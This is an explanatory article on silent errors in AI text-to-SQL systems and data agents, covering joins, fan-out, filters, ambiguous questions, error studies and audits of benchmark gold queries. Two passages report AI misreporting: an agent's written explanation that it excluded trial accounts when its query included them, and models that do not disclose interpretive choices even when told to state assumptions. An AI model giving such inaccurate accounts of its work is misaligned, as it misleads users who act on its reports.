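# Catching silently wrong answers from AI agents that query business data

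## From a question to a number: tables, queries and silent errors

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, now do this well enough that companies let employees get answers directly from their databases instead of waiting for an analyst. A sales manager types "What is our revenue by region from paying customers?" and gets back a short table of figures. A data agent is an AI system that does the same job over several steps. It chooses sources, runs queries or code, and reports a result.

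The manager may move staff or budget based on that table. But a database computes what the query specifies, which may not be what the manager meant, so a query can run without an error and return the wrong figure. A silent error is a wrong answer with no error message or other sign of failure. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) call a failed query safe for people who do not read SQL, because they can see the failure. The dangerous case is a query that runs and returns a plausible but wrong number. Such numbers are hard to catch largely because of how a database produces them, as an example company with three customers can show.

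### Tables, keys and joins

A relational database stores data in tables with named columns. Each row records one thing, such as a customer or an order. The example company has three tables.

Customers:

| customer_id | region | plan |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | North | paying |
| c2 | North | trial |
| c3 | South | paying |

Orders:

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | c1 | 100 |
| o2 | c1 | 50 |
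| o3 | c2 | 80 |
| o4 | c3 | 120 |

Shipments:

| shipment_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| s1 | o1 |
| s2 | o1 |
| s3 | o2 |
| s4 | o3 |

Order o1 went out in two parcels, and o4 has not gone out yet.

In the customers table, customer_id is a primary key, meaning every row has a different value, so "c1" identifies exactly one customer. The orders table repeats those values to show who placed each order. A column that refers to another table's key like this is a foreign key. Keys let the company store a customer's region once instead of copying it onto every order. But calculating revenue by region then requires both tables, because the amounts are in orders and the regions are in customers.

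A join combines them. *Table Expressions*, a page in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, explains that the default kind, an inner join, returns one row for each pair of rows that satisfies the join condition. So a row with two matches appears twice, and a row with no match does not appear. A left join also keeps the unmatched rows of the first table, with nulls (markers for a missing value) in the second table's columns. In the PostgreSQL tutorial page *Joins Between Tables*, an inner join of weather readings to a list of cities returns two rows for San Francisco but, without any warning, omits the reading for Hayward because the list has no entry for that city.

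Two more operations finish the job. A filter, written WHERE, keeps only the rows for which some condition is true. Grouping, written GROUP BY, collapses the rows that share a value into one row per group, and SUM adds up a column within each group. The right query for the manager's question needs all of these:

```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
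WHERE c.plan = 'paying'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

The letters c and o are short names for the two tables. A plain JOIN is an inner join, which here yields four rows, one per order, each with its customer's region and plan. The filter removes o3, which belongs to the trial customer. Grouping puts o1 and o2 under North and o4 under South, giving the correct sums of 150 for North and 120 for South.

### How a system gets from question to figure

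In the simplest text-to-SQL system, a language model receives the question along with the names of the database's tables and columns, and perhaps some notes on what they contain. The model writes a query, the database runs it, and the model turns the returned rows into a sentence or a small table. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a design study of such systems in companies, describes the model as a translator and summarizer. The database, not the model, adds up the values, and it does so correctly, so a wrong figure usually comes from an error in translating the question into a query. The error can also be in the summary, if the query returns a figure for one region and the written reply names another.

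One query is often not enough. Company data tends to be spread across many database systems, with duplicates and inconsistencies between them and some key information buried in text (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*). Data agents are meant for that setting. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that works across 70,000 datasets, where finding the right table can take an analyst a long time. The agent looks for relevant tables, inspects them, writes and runs queries, and examines the intermediate results. If a step returns zero rows because of a bad join or filter, the agent looks for the cause and tries again. Then it writes up its findings.

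For the revenue question, an agent of this kind might find the orders table and an older copy of it, look at a few rows of each, list the values in the plan column, and then write the query. It can go wrong at any of these steps. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) observe that turning a question into code commits an agent to a source, a scope, a meaning for each field and a statistical definition. A missing file stops the work, but an agent can make a wrong commitment and keep going, so later steps build on the error. In one of their cases, a system ran an inner join that dropped a whole year of data, and it carried on.

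That case also shows the limit of self-checking. An agent that investigates empty results will catch a join that matches nothing, but it gets no such cue from a join that matches only most of the rows or matches some of them twice.

### Wrong figures from queries that run

Take the right query and leave out one line:

```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
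GROUP BY c.region;
```

The result is North 230, South 120. The North total includes the trial customer's order for 80, but a reader can't tell that from the number 230. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, use almost the same case, a question about revenue by region that excludes trial accounts. They point out that the agent may write in its explanation that it excluded trial accounts when the query it ran included them. A reader who checked only the explanation would miss the error.

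In the next mistake, the query keeps the filter but joins a table that the question does not need. A system might do this because it copied the joins from an earlier query about deliveries.

```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
LEFT JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE c.plan = 'paying'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

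Order o1 has two shipments, so after the join it appears in two rows, each with the full amount of 100. The North total becomes 100 + 100 + 50 = 250. South stays at 120 because the left join keeps o4 even though it has no shipment. The repetition of o1 is an example of fan-out, in which a join repeats a record that matches several others and later sums count it more than once. The size of the error depends on how many parcels each order took, which is unrelated to revenue.

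Now delete one word, so that the left join becomes an inner join:

```sql
SELECT c.region, SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE c.plan = 'paying'
GROUP BY c.region;
```

North is 250 again, for the same reason. But o4, the only paying order in the South, has no shipment, so it drops out. The result then has no row for South, rather than a row showing zero revenue. The manager would surely notice this with two regions, but probably not with forty, or with a single company-wide total.

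| Version of the query | North | South | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right query | 150 | 120 | none |
| No filter on plan | 230 | 120 | none |
| Left join to shipments | 250 | 120 | none |
| Inner join to shipments | 250 | no row | none |

A left join can also drop unmatched rows, as an inner join does, depending on where a condition is placed. In an example from the PostgreSQL manual, a left join returns three rows when a condition is in the join clause and one row when the same condition is in the WHERE clause. Both versions contain the word LEFT, so someone skimming the query would think it kept unmatched rows.

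Xu and colleagues at OpenAI list many-to-many joins, misapplied filters and mishandled nulls as common faults that "silently invalidate results". These are beginners' mistakes in a five-line query, but the example they give is a query of more than 180 lines.

### A wrong definition

The fourth kind of mistake does not show up in the joins or the filter. Suppose the company also keeps a table of refunds, and its only entry shows that customer c3 got 30 back on order o4. Revenue in the South is then either 120 or 90, depending on whether refunds are subtracted.

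Both conventions are in common use. Google's *[GA4] Transactions report*, a help page for its web analytics service, defines purchase revenue as purchases, in-app purchases and subscriptions minus refunds. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, distinguishes gross sales, before any deductions, from net sales, after discounts, returns and other allowances. The right answer in the example, South 120, assumes that the company counts revenue before refunds. If its finance department had chosen to subtract refunds, the same query would be wrong.

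The tables record that a refund took place and how large it was, but not whether to subtract it. Somebody made that decision in a meeting or wrote it in an accounting manual. Some companies write such decisions into a semantic layer, a maintained set of business definitions from which software builds the queries. The tables can't settle what "paying" means either. Customer c2 is on a trial plan but placed an order for 80, so a newcomer could fairly call c2 a paying customer. The query is right only because this company uses "paying" to refer to a customer's plan.

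### Loud failures and silent ones

If the model had misspelled c.region as c.regoin, the database would have returned an error message instead of running the query. In a loud failure like this, the manager gets no figure and so cannot act on a wrong one, and the system can send the error message back to the model for another attempt.

*TAHOE* (2026), which describes a method for learning from text-to-SQL failures, divides them into syntax errors and semantic errors. The database engine rejects a query with a syntax error, so software can verify the failure objectively. A query with a semantic error runs but returns incorrect data, and detecting the error takes either a known correct answer or a human check. In day-to-day use there is no known correct answer, because users are asking the system to find it.

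*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), on queries for Oracle databases, separates three outcomes of running a generated query: an error, an empty result and a non-empty result. An empty result often means that a filter is too strict, for instance because it searches for a region name that does not occur in the data, but it can also be the true answer to a narrow question. In the example, a filter for 'Paying' with a capital P would return nothing in a database that distinguishes capitals, and the manager would be suspicious at once, knowing that the company has paying customers. Anyone who knows the business would probably notice a failure like this, whereas almost nobody would notice that North 250 is wrong.

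Researchers have reference answers, so they can measure how often a query runs but returns the wrong result. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the gold query for each question is the one the benchmark treats as correct. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the generated query returns the same result as the gold query on one test database. In a small test on 100 benchmark questions, with one small model and a deliberately simple setup, Dutta and Moharir found that 82 to 84% of the queries ran, depending on the prompt, but only 20 to 24% returned the reference result, so most of the queries that ran missed it. Tuned systems reach far higher rates, and some of the mismatches may be defensible readings of the question.

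Matching the gold result doesn't prove that a query is sound either. Suppose the query with the left join to shipments uses SUM(DISTINCT o.amount), which adds each different amount only once. On the example data, it returns North 150 and South 120, which matches the gold result only because no two orders in the same region have the same amount. If customer c1 places another order for 50, the true North figure rises to 200, but the query still returns 150.

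### Ambiguous questions

In all the wrong versions so far, except for the refunds, the question had one meaning and the query failed to compute it. Often, though, the question itself is ambiguous. In their work on unstated choices, Xu and colleagues give the example of "average rental price per day" for films. Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. Neither calculation is a mistake, but a system that returns $2.00 without comment has made what they call a silent choice. For someone who meant the other calculation, the effect is the same as a silent error.

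They then tested whether models make such choices because they cannot do better. For each of 204 test cases, they wrote three requests that differed in a single phrase. One asked for the first calculation, one asked for the second, and one did not specify which to use. Four models usually computed each version correctly when the request specified it. In cases where a model could compute both, it returned both in response to the unspecified request only 15 to 58% of the time, even though the prompt told it to state its assumptions and supply alternatives. So the models mostly had the ability but did not report the choice. Checking for faulty SQL will not catch this problem, because the query is correct for one of the two readings.

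Questions like that were common in a study by Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026), *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*. They gave 80 university students a rough description of a database, on either employees or scientific publications, and a problem to solve with it. Of the 887 questions the students wrote, about half were ambiguous and only about 36% had a single clear translation into SQL. One student asked for the "five top paid departments", which could mean the largest total pay or the highest average. The rest, 12% for the employee database and 18% for the publications one, had no valid translation, often because they referred to data that the database did not contain, such as reader ratings. A system that always produces a query has to substitute something for the missing ratings, which can also produce a plausible wrong answer.

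The figure of one half probably overstates the risk of getting a wrong number. Many of the ambiguous questions only failed to specify which columns to show, such as whether a list of publications should include the year. In others, the students assumed that the system knew things about them, which the researchers attributed to their own questionnaire. Lectures on SQL did not seem to make the students' questions clearer, though. The share of clear questions was 36.5% before the lectures and 35.6% after.

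Commercial systems handle ambiguous questions differently. According to Xu, Lin and Ma, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines a question that its classifier marks as ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks the user to clarify if whoever set it up has instructed it to. When these assistants answer, they choose one interpretation and state it. OpenAI's internal agent also asks for clarification, but if no reply comes, it uses a default. For a question about business growth with no dates, it may use the last seven days or the last 30. Either is reasonable, and the agent lists its assumptions next to the answer, but this safeguard depends on people reading the list.

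People can disagree about whether a question is ambiguous or a query is wrong. *LLMs and SQL*, a page from Stanford's CS145, a course that teaches SQL, shows two queries for "users who don't listen to Taylor Swift", one returning four users and the other one. The page attributes the difference to the ambiguity of English. But three of the four users on the longer list had listened to her songs, and it is hard to imagine who would ask for "users who don't listen to Taylor Swift" and want that list. Xu, Lin and Ma faced the same difficulty. Two of them reviewed every candidate case by hand and kept only those in which a reasonable analyst could mean either thing, which removed about a quarter of the cases that had passed their automatic checks.

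### Bad source data

A clear question and a correct query can still produce a wrong figure if the data in the tables is wrong. At OpenAI, an employee asked the agent why use of a product feature had dipped in December. The agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on November 13, 2025 and caused an undercount. Any query that counted the logged events would have shown a fall in use that had not happened.

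Duplicate rows can cause the same kind of error. Holistics, a maker of business intelligence software, warns in its documentation about a technique for correcting fan-out that relies on a declared primary key. If the key is not unique, the query still runs but returns wrong numbers. In the example company, if someone accidentally enters customer c1 twice and the database does not enforce the key, each of that customer's orders matches two rows, and the correct query from the start of the example returns North 300. Reading the SQL would not reveal the error, because the SQL is correct. Someone would have to look at the rows behind the total.

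## Error studies: what is wrong in queries that run

To learn how text-to-SQL systems fail, researchers run them on a benchmark, keep the queries whose results differ from the gold result, and label the mistakes. The studies in this section use two benchmarks, Spider and BIRD. Spider has about 10,000 questions on small databases, covering subjects such as football and colleges. BIRD is harder because its databases hold more tables and rows and its questions need more calculation. Many of its questions come with a note that explains a term or a code.

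### Similar mistakes before and after GPT-4

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4 in several stages, with three older systems, SmBop, BRIDGE and GAZP, which are smaller neural networks trained specifically to write SQL. On 2,288 Spider questions, excluding the hardest level, SmBop produced 431 wrong queries, BRIDGE 853, GAZP 1,062 and DIN-SQL 304. Four of the researchers worked out the error categories on samples, and two labelled the rest.

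DIN-SQL made fewer mistakes than the older systems, but of much the same kinds. The filter was wrong in 31 to 48% of the older systems' failed queries and 42% of DIN-SQL's. For joins, the figures were 18 to 32% and 20%. For the SELECT clause, which lists what the query should return, they were 23 to 26% and 31%. Of the questions DIN-SQL failed on, 92% had also caused at least one older system to fail. All four systems failed on 129 questions, but they all made the same type of error on only about 8% of those.

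Changing a single word would have repaired 58 of DIN-SQL's 304 wrong queries. In 36 of the 304, a value had the wrong capitalization, such as "Yes" where the database has "yes". A query with that mistake usually returns nothing, like the filter for 'Paying' in the example company, so a user might notice it. Other mistakes produce an answer that doesn't look wrong. For the question "How many games are played for all students?", the gold query adds up a column of games played. All four systems instead counted the rows of a table that lists which student plays which game, which also gives a whole number.

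The study's categories do not include queries that the database refuses to run, so its counts cannot show what share of the failures was silent.

### Errors that stop a query and errors that do not

*A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) kept that distinction. In-context learning gives the model table descriptions, and often a few worked examples, in the prompt instead of training it further. The researchers ran four systems of this kind, DIN-SQL, MAC-SQL, CHESS and DEA-SQL, on BIRD and Spider with GPT-3.5, and repeated some runs with GPT-4o. Of 12,340 queries, 4,602 did not return the gold result. Three of the researchers examined these by hand, which took about 840 hours of work.

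Their taxonomy has seven categories containing 27 named error types and two catch-alls. One category is for mismatches that were not the system's fault. The researchers excluded 1,905 such queries from their error statistics, about half of them because the gold query was wrong. The remaining queries contain 3,655 errors, and a single query can contain several.

The categories depend on what a person needs to know in order to see the mistake, which makes them useful for thinking about review. Adding up the published counts gives this picture:

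| What a checker needs in order to see the error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the database usually refuses the query | 11% | calling a function that the database lacks |
| The query, and sometimes the database | 15% | searching a column for a value it never contains |
| The question as well | 31% | returning the highest view count when the question asks whose post it was |
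| Not classified | 43% | mostly queries that need a complete rewrite |

Schema errors, such as querying a column that a table does not have, caused 81% of the execution failures, and syntax errors caused the other 19%. Schema errors made up about 9% of all errors.

Even a missing column does not always produce an error message. Suppose that someone at the example company asks for the revenue from customers who have had at least one parcel, and a system writes this:

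```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM shipments);
```

The shipments table has no customer_id column. But standard SQL lets a nested query use the outer query's columns, so customer_id refers to the column in orders. Every order then passes the filter, and the query returns 350 instead of 230. Shen and colleagues found the same fault in a query that MAC-SQL generated for a database of bank clients and their cards.

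Other silent errors occur because SQLite, the small database engine used to run every query, is lenient. If a system compares a column with a list of values but writes = instead of IN, SQLite uses the first value and ignores the rest. If a query puts a non-existent column name in quotation marks, SQLite treats the name as text. PostgreSQL would reject both queries. Both databases also drop the fraction when they divide one whole number by another. One query returned 1 for this reason when the right answer was 1.416.

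### Joins, filters, columns and misread questions

In the same study, the most common named type of error on BIRD was returning the wrong column or expression (383 of 2,620 errors). Often the query calculated a ratio with the wrong numerator or denominator. This type is likely to matter in business reporting, because a conversion rate with the wrong denominator is still a percentage. The next most common types were using values that the column never contains (233), wrong tables (212) and wrong conditions (205).

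Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, studied only wrong queries that run. They removed faulty gold queries from part of BIRD, then collected output from CHESS with GPT-4o and from two models trained for SQL, RESDSQL and CodeS. Two doctoral students independently labelled 999 wrong queries using nine categories with 31 subtypes, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. Mistakes with columns and tables were the most frequent, followed by those with conditions and values.

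The percentages in the paper's detection results imply the sizes of most subtypes. By that calculation, about 360 of the 999 queries used a wrong column, 238 used a wrong value, 119 used an unneeded table, 118 lacked a condition stated in the question, and 79 joined tables on the wrong columns. In the example company, the join to shipments adds an unneeded table.

But an unneeded table often does no harm. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) includes an automatic check for joins with more tables than the question requires. Of the queries it flagged from a plain prompt on BIRD, only 46% were wrong. Whether an extra join corrupts a total depends on how many rows match.

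Such labels show where a query is wrong but not why the model made the mistake. In *PV-SQL*, Tian and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o sort failures on BIRD questions by cause. The failures came from six models, ranging from GPT-4o to a very small open model. GPT-4o attributed 41% to wrong assumptions about the database, such as searching for "California" when the table has "CA", 25% to misreading the question, and 34% to writing the wrong SQL despite understanding both the database and the question.

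These three figures are rough. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and found 12 wrong, which is a large error rate compared with the gaps between the causes. It is also hard to tell from a wrong query whether a model understood the question, since a person who misread it might have written the same SQL.

The table shows the four sets of figures side by side. The shares from Ning and colleagues are for DIN-SQL only, and those from Shen and colleagues are for BIRD only.

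| Kind of mistake | Ning and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Tian and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins and tables | 20% | 12% | 12% unneeded table, 8% wrong join condition | no category |
| Filters and values | 42% | 17% | 24% wrong value, 12% missing condition | no category |
| Aggregation | 10% grouping, 5% function | 3% | 7% function | no category |
| Column choice | 31% | 15% | 36% | no category |
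| Misread question | no category | no category | no category | 25% |
| Misread database | no category | no category | no category | 41% |
| Share of what | 304 wrong queries | 2,620 errors | 999 wrong queries | failed questions |

The percentages within each row are not directly comparable. Shen and colleagues report shares of errors, over a third of which they could not classify, so their percentages are bound to be lower than shares of wrong queries. In the column-choice row, Ning and colleagues count any fault in the SELECT clause, even a wrong aggregate function, while Liu and colleagues count a wrong column anywhere in the query.

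The studies also classify the same mistake differently. For example, a query might search for gender = 'Female' in a table that uses 'F'. Ning and colleagues call this a filter error, Shen and colleagues call it a violation of the database's conventions, and Liu and colleagues call it a value error. Tian and Zhang would probably count it as a misread database. The term "semantic error" also has two meanings. Gong and colleagues use it for any query that runs and returns a wrong result, while Shen and colleagues use it only for errors that nobody could detect without knowing the question. One study can therefore report that 31% of errors are semantic and another that nearly all are, without contradicting each other.

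The studies support a rough ordering of mistakes by frequency. Filters, values and column choice account for more of the classified mistakes than aggregation does. Joins and table choice fall in between, though their exact place depends on how the mistakes are counted.

None of these taxonomies has a separate category for fan-out. The closest error type in Shen and colleagues is counting the wrong thing. For example, a system was asked how many molecules have a triple bond and counted rows in a table of bonds, so a molecule with two triple bonds would count twice. Shen and colleagues found 43 errors of this type on BIRD, under 2% of the total. A company that mostly asks for totals could see far more fan-out errors, because fan-out affects sums the most and Spider and BIRD questions often ask for a name or a list.

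### How many failures run cleanly

The studies agree much better on the share of failures that produce an error message, which is small. Liu and colleagues found that 658 of CodeS's 667 failures on BIRD and 168 of its 170 on Spider were queries that ran. *ERRORLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of wrong queries in pilot experiments raised an execution warning. A later check for execution errors caught 2.95% of GPT-4o's wrong queries on BIRD, or about 20 of 677.

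Gong and colleagues counted the incorrect queries that still ran for four systems on BIRD, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a plain prompt, 589 of 684 incorrect queries ran. For CHESS, the most accurate of the four systems, 490 of 497 did.

A query can run but return a suspicious result, such as no rows, a column of zeros or a column of nulls. Gong and colleagues also counted these. Subtracting them leaves the wrong queries whose results look ordinary. The next table gives both shares and lists the systems in order of accuracy.

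| System | Accuracy on BIRD | Failures | Ran | Ran with an ordinary-looking result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 989 | 84% | 53% |
| Plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 684 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 677 | 97% | not counted |
| CodeS | 57% | 667 | 99% | not counted |
| MAC-SQL, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 631 | 95% | 89% |
| CHESS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 497 | 99% | 86% |

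Some of these failures are not real, because the gold query was wrong. Shen and colleagues found between 158 and 179 such cases for each system they ran on BIRD. If each row includes about 170 of these cases, and all of those queries ran, excluding them would make the share of failures that ran 82% for the plain prompt and 98% for CHESS, so the gap remains.

### Whether failures become more silent as systems improve

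Accuracy rises from the top of the table to the bottom, and the share of failures that ran roughly rises with it, but this is weak evidence for a trend. Only four of the systems come from the same study, and those four all use the same model. The plain prompt, GPT-4o and CodeS have almost the same accuracy, yet their shares range from 86% to 99%. On Spider, where Gong and colleagues tested three of their systems, the share was already between 93% and 97%.

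Shen and colleagues made a more telling comparison by keeping the system and changing the model. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 in MAC-SQL, the share of errors that normally stop a query fell from 12% to 4% on BIRD and from 13% to zero on Spider. In DEA-SQL, it fell from 16% to 1% on Spider. The better model also made fewer silent errors, but errors that normally stop a query declined faster.

The software around the model has a similar effect, because many systems retry when the database returns an error. Shen and colleagues tried a repair step triggered by execution problems on the BIRD queries that MAC-SQL had written with GPT-3.5. Errors that stop a query, which a user would have noticed anyway, fell from 96 to 29, while all other errors together fell only from 690 to 628.

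This may also explain why MAC-SQL has the highest share of ordinary-looking failures in the table. Its repair step responds to empty results and nulls as well as error messages. Only 40 of its 601 wrong queries that ran gave a suspicious result, compared with 309 of 835 for DIN-SQL. DIN-SQL asks the model to recheck its query but doesn't show it any results.

In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, repairing only the errors behind a suspicious answer would have produced a more plausible wrong one. The question was how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The generated query misspelled the branch's name in lower case and searched for 'Female' instead of 'F', so it returned 0, which anyone who knew the bank would have doubted. But the query also joined clients to accounts by matching client numbers with unrelated account numbers. With only the name and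 the code corrected, it would have returned 23 instead of the correct answer, 26.

A system can have a higher share of silent failures and still give users fewer wrong answers. Compared with the plain prompt, CHESS reduced the number of queries that failed to run from 95 to 7, and the number that ran but were wrong from 589 to 490. Among queries with ordinary-looking results, about 37% were wrong for the plain prompt and 29% for CHESS. CHESS users would therefore see fewer wrong figures but also far fewer error messages, and might well trust the system more than a 29% error rate warrants.

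There is less evidence on whether the remaining errors also change in kind. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the published SQLENS counts in *Reward Blindness* and compared which of its automatic checks raised flags. The share of flags about joins rose from 12% for DIN-SQL to 18% for CHESS, and the share about similar tables or columns rose from about 15% to 22%. This would fit with better systems no longer searching for impossible values but still choosing the wrong one of two similar tables. However, the flags are not confirmed errors, and almost half the CHESS queries flagged for an unneeded join returned the right result. The researchers also treat the comparison as weak because the systems differ in many ways.

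### Benchmark databases and company data

The part of BIRD that these studies use has 11 databases, far fewer sources than OpenAI's internal agent has to search. Choosing the wrong one of two similar tables was already a common error in BIRD. A company that keeps old copies and near-duplicates of its tables gives a system many more chances to make that error, though the studies offer no way to estimate how many more.

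BIRD's notes also make its questions easier. For the Jesenik question, the note explains that region names are in a column called A2 and that female means gender = 'F'. A company's database may have no such notes. A disagreement like the one over refunds in the example company is unlikely to show up in these counts, because a benchmark has one gold query per question and usually supplies the definition behind it. The studies therefore probably understate how often a wrong definition causes a wrong figure.

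The models are old as well. Most of the counts of silent failures come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024, and the newest models in Tian and Zhang's sample are from 2025. Current models are much better at writing code, so the failure rates in the table are too high for them. The share of failed queries that run without an error is less likely to have fallen, because it was already between 95 and 99% for four of the six systems, and both better models and automatic retries raise it. But none of these studies measured that share on a current model.

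The shares of different mistakes also vary from one set of questions to another. Wrong tables made up 22% of the semantic errors that Shen and colleagues found on BIRD and 35% on Spider, even though the same people labelled the errors and mostly the same systems wrote the queries. NL2SQL-BUGs was assembled to have about half wrong queries, so its proportions don't show how often a user gets a wrong answer. To measure its own error rate, a company would have to sample the questions its employees ask and check the answers, including those nobody has complained about.

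## Audits of benchmarks: how far accuracy scores can be trusted

The error counts so far come from comparing query results with those of gold queries, and this comparison can mislead. A wrong query can match the gold result by luck, as the one with SUM(DISTINCT) did, and a correct query can fail to match because the gold query is wrong. Several groups have rechecked the gold queries in BIRD and Spider, and most report errors in between a quarter and three fifths of the questions.

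### Wrong queries that return the right total

In the example company, the unneeded left join to shipments inflates the North total only because order o1 went out in two parcels. If a benchmark used the same company without shipment s2, no order would have more than one parcel, so the join would repeat no orders and the wrong query would return the right totals. Removing the trial customer's order o3 instead would hide the missing filter on plan. The table gives the totals for North and South.

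| Version of the query | Original data | Without shipment s2 | Without order o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right query | 150, 120 | 150, 120 | 150, 120 |
| No filter on plan | 230, 120 | 230, 120 | 150, 120 |
| Left join to shipments | 250, 120 | 150, 120 | 250, 120 |

A different wrong query passes on each of the two reduced databases, so a benchmark that ran every query on both would catch both mistakes. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) built on this idea in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*. They made near-copies of each gold query, each with a small change, then generated random databases and kept a small set on which the near-copies gave different results from the gold query. A generated query has to return the same results as the gold query on every database in that set.

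Wrong queries return the right result by luck often enough to matter. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions. For six questions, they also had to change the data because a wrong query returned the same result as the corrected one. One of these was about the slowest lap time, in a database that stored times as text. Sorting text puts "11:00" before "2:00", but no lap in the data was slow enough to expose the mistake, so the researchers added a driver with an eleven-minute lap.

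### Why no program can compare every pair of queries

It would be better to prove that two queries return the same result on every possible database. But this problem is undecidable for full relational queries, which means no program can solve it for every pair. The core operations of SQL can express the statements of first-order logic, the formal language of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every such statement, whether some finite set of data satisfies it. A program that could always tell whether two queries are equivalent could decide this, by checking whether the query that expresses the statement is equivalent to one that always returns nothing.

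Equivalence is decidable for some restricted classes of queries. The best-known class is conjunctive queries, which join tables, keep rows where values are equal and pick columns, with no negation, OR or sums. Chandra and Merlin showed in 1977 how to compare two of these when duplicate rows don't matter. Their test runs the second query on a tiny database that contains only the rows the first query needs to produce one result, then swaps the queries and repeats. The queries are equivalent if each returns the other's result. But SQL normally keeps duplicates, and fan-out consists of them. When duplicates count, two conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they are the same apart from the names and order of their parts. The manager's revenue query is outside this class anyway, because it uses SUM.

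Showing that two queries differ is easier than proving that they are equivalent. A program can try every database with one row per table, then two, and so on. If the queries differ, it will eventually find a database on which they return different results, but if they are equivalent, it will search forever. Bounded equivalence checkers therefore stop at a fixed table size and use logical solvers instead of trying every database in turn. One customer, one order and two shipments are enough to expose the unneeded join in the example.

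*Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined these methods. Its checker first calls SQLSolver, which can prove some pairs of queries equivalent on all databases. If that fails, it calls VeriEQL, a bounded checker, with tables of up to ten rows. If VeriEQL runs out of time or gives an unreliable result, the checker uses a test suite instead.

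All these methods still use the gold query as the standard. If the gold query is wrong, a stricter comparison is more likely to mark a correct query as wrong, because the two are less likely to match by chance.

### Right queries marked wrong

Suppose the person who wrote the gold query for the revenue question had mistakenly added the join to shipments. The gold result for the North would be 250, so a system that returned the correct answer, 150, would get no credit, while one that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

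Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, found that in one of Spider's databases, every airport code in the flights table begins with a stray space, so a join to the airports table matches none of the 1,200 flights. Spider's development set, the public questions researchers use to choose between systems, has 80 questions about this database, and the gold queries for 50 of them return an empty or wrong result. A system that noticed and removed the spaces could lose credit for doing so.

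Only three of Spider's 11,840 gold queries fail to run. The other faulty queries run without an error, just as an agent's silently wrong queries do. One of them has a join with no condition, so it pairs every row of one table with every row of the other and returns all 18,228 players in the database instead of 13.

### An audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and colleagues checked 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, which BIRD's makers selected from its development set, and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. Spider 2.0 succeeds Spider and uses company-style databases that often have over 1,000 columns. The Snow version runs on the Snowflake database service and has 547 questions, but its makers have published gold queries for only 121.

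First, an agent called SAR-Agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, examined each question and its gold query. It wrote small queries to test the gold query one part at a time, then reported any errors. Two of the four researchers independently checked every reported error, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty questions that experts at the company Arcwise had found in 2024.

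They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0 questions (62.8%). A question can have several kinds of error, so the rows below add up to more than these totals.

| Error pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | including boundary values that the question excludes |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 | counting rows that a join has repeated |
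| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | treating "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten |
| The question or the output format is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "doctor's diagnosis", when two tables have a diagnosis column |

Misreading the data was the most common error pattern in both BIRD and Spider 2.0. In BIRD's student club database, an event can have several budget rows, and some gold queries don't add them up. In four of the Spider 2.0 questions, the gold query has a fan-out error, a type that barely appears in the error taxonomies.

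These faults are usually called "annotation errors", but here the term also covers questions that are merely ambiguous. At least 185 BIRD questions (37%) have other faults, even if none of the 78 ambiguous ones do. For Spider 2.0, the minimum is 58 of 121 (48%).

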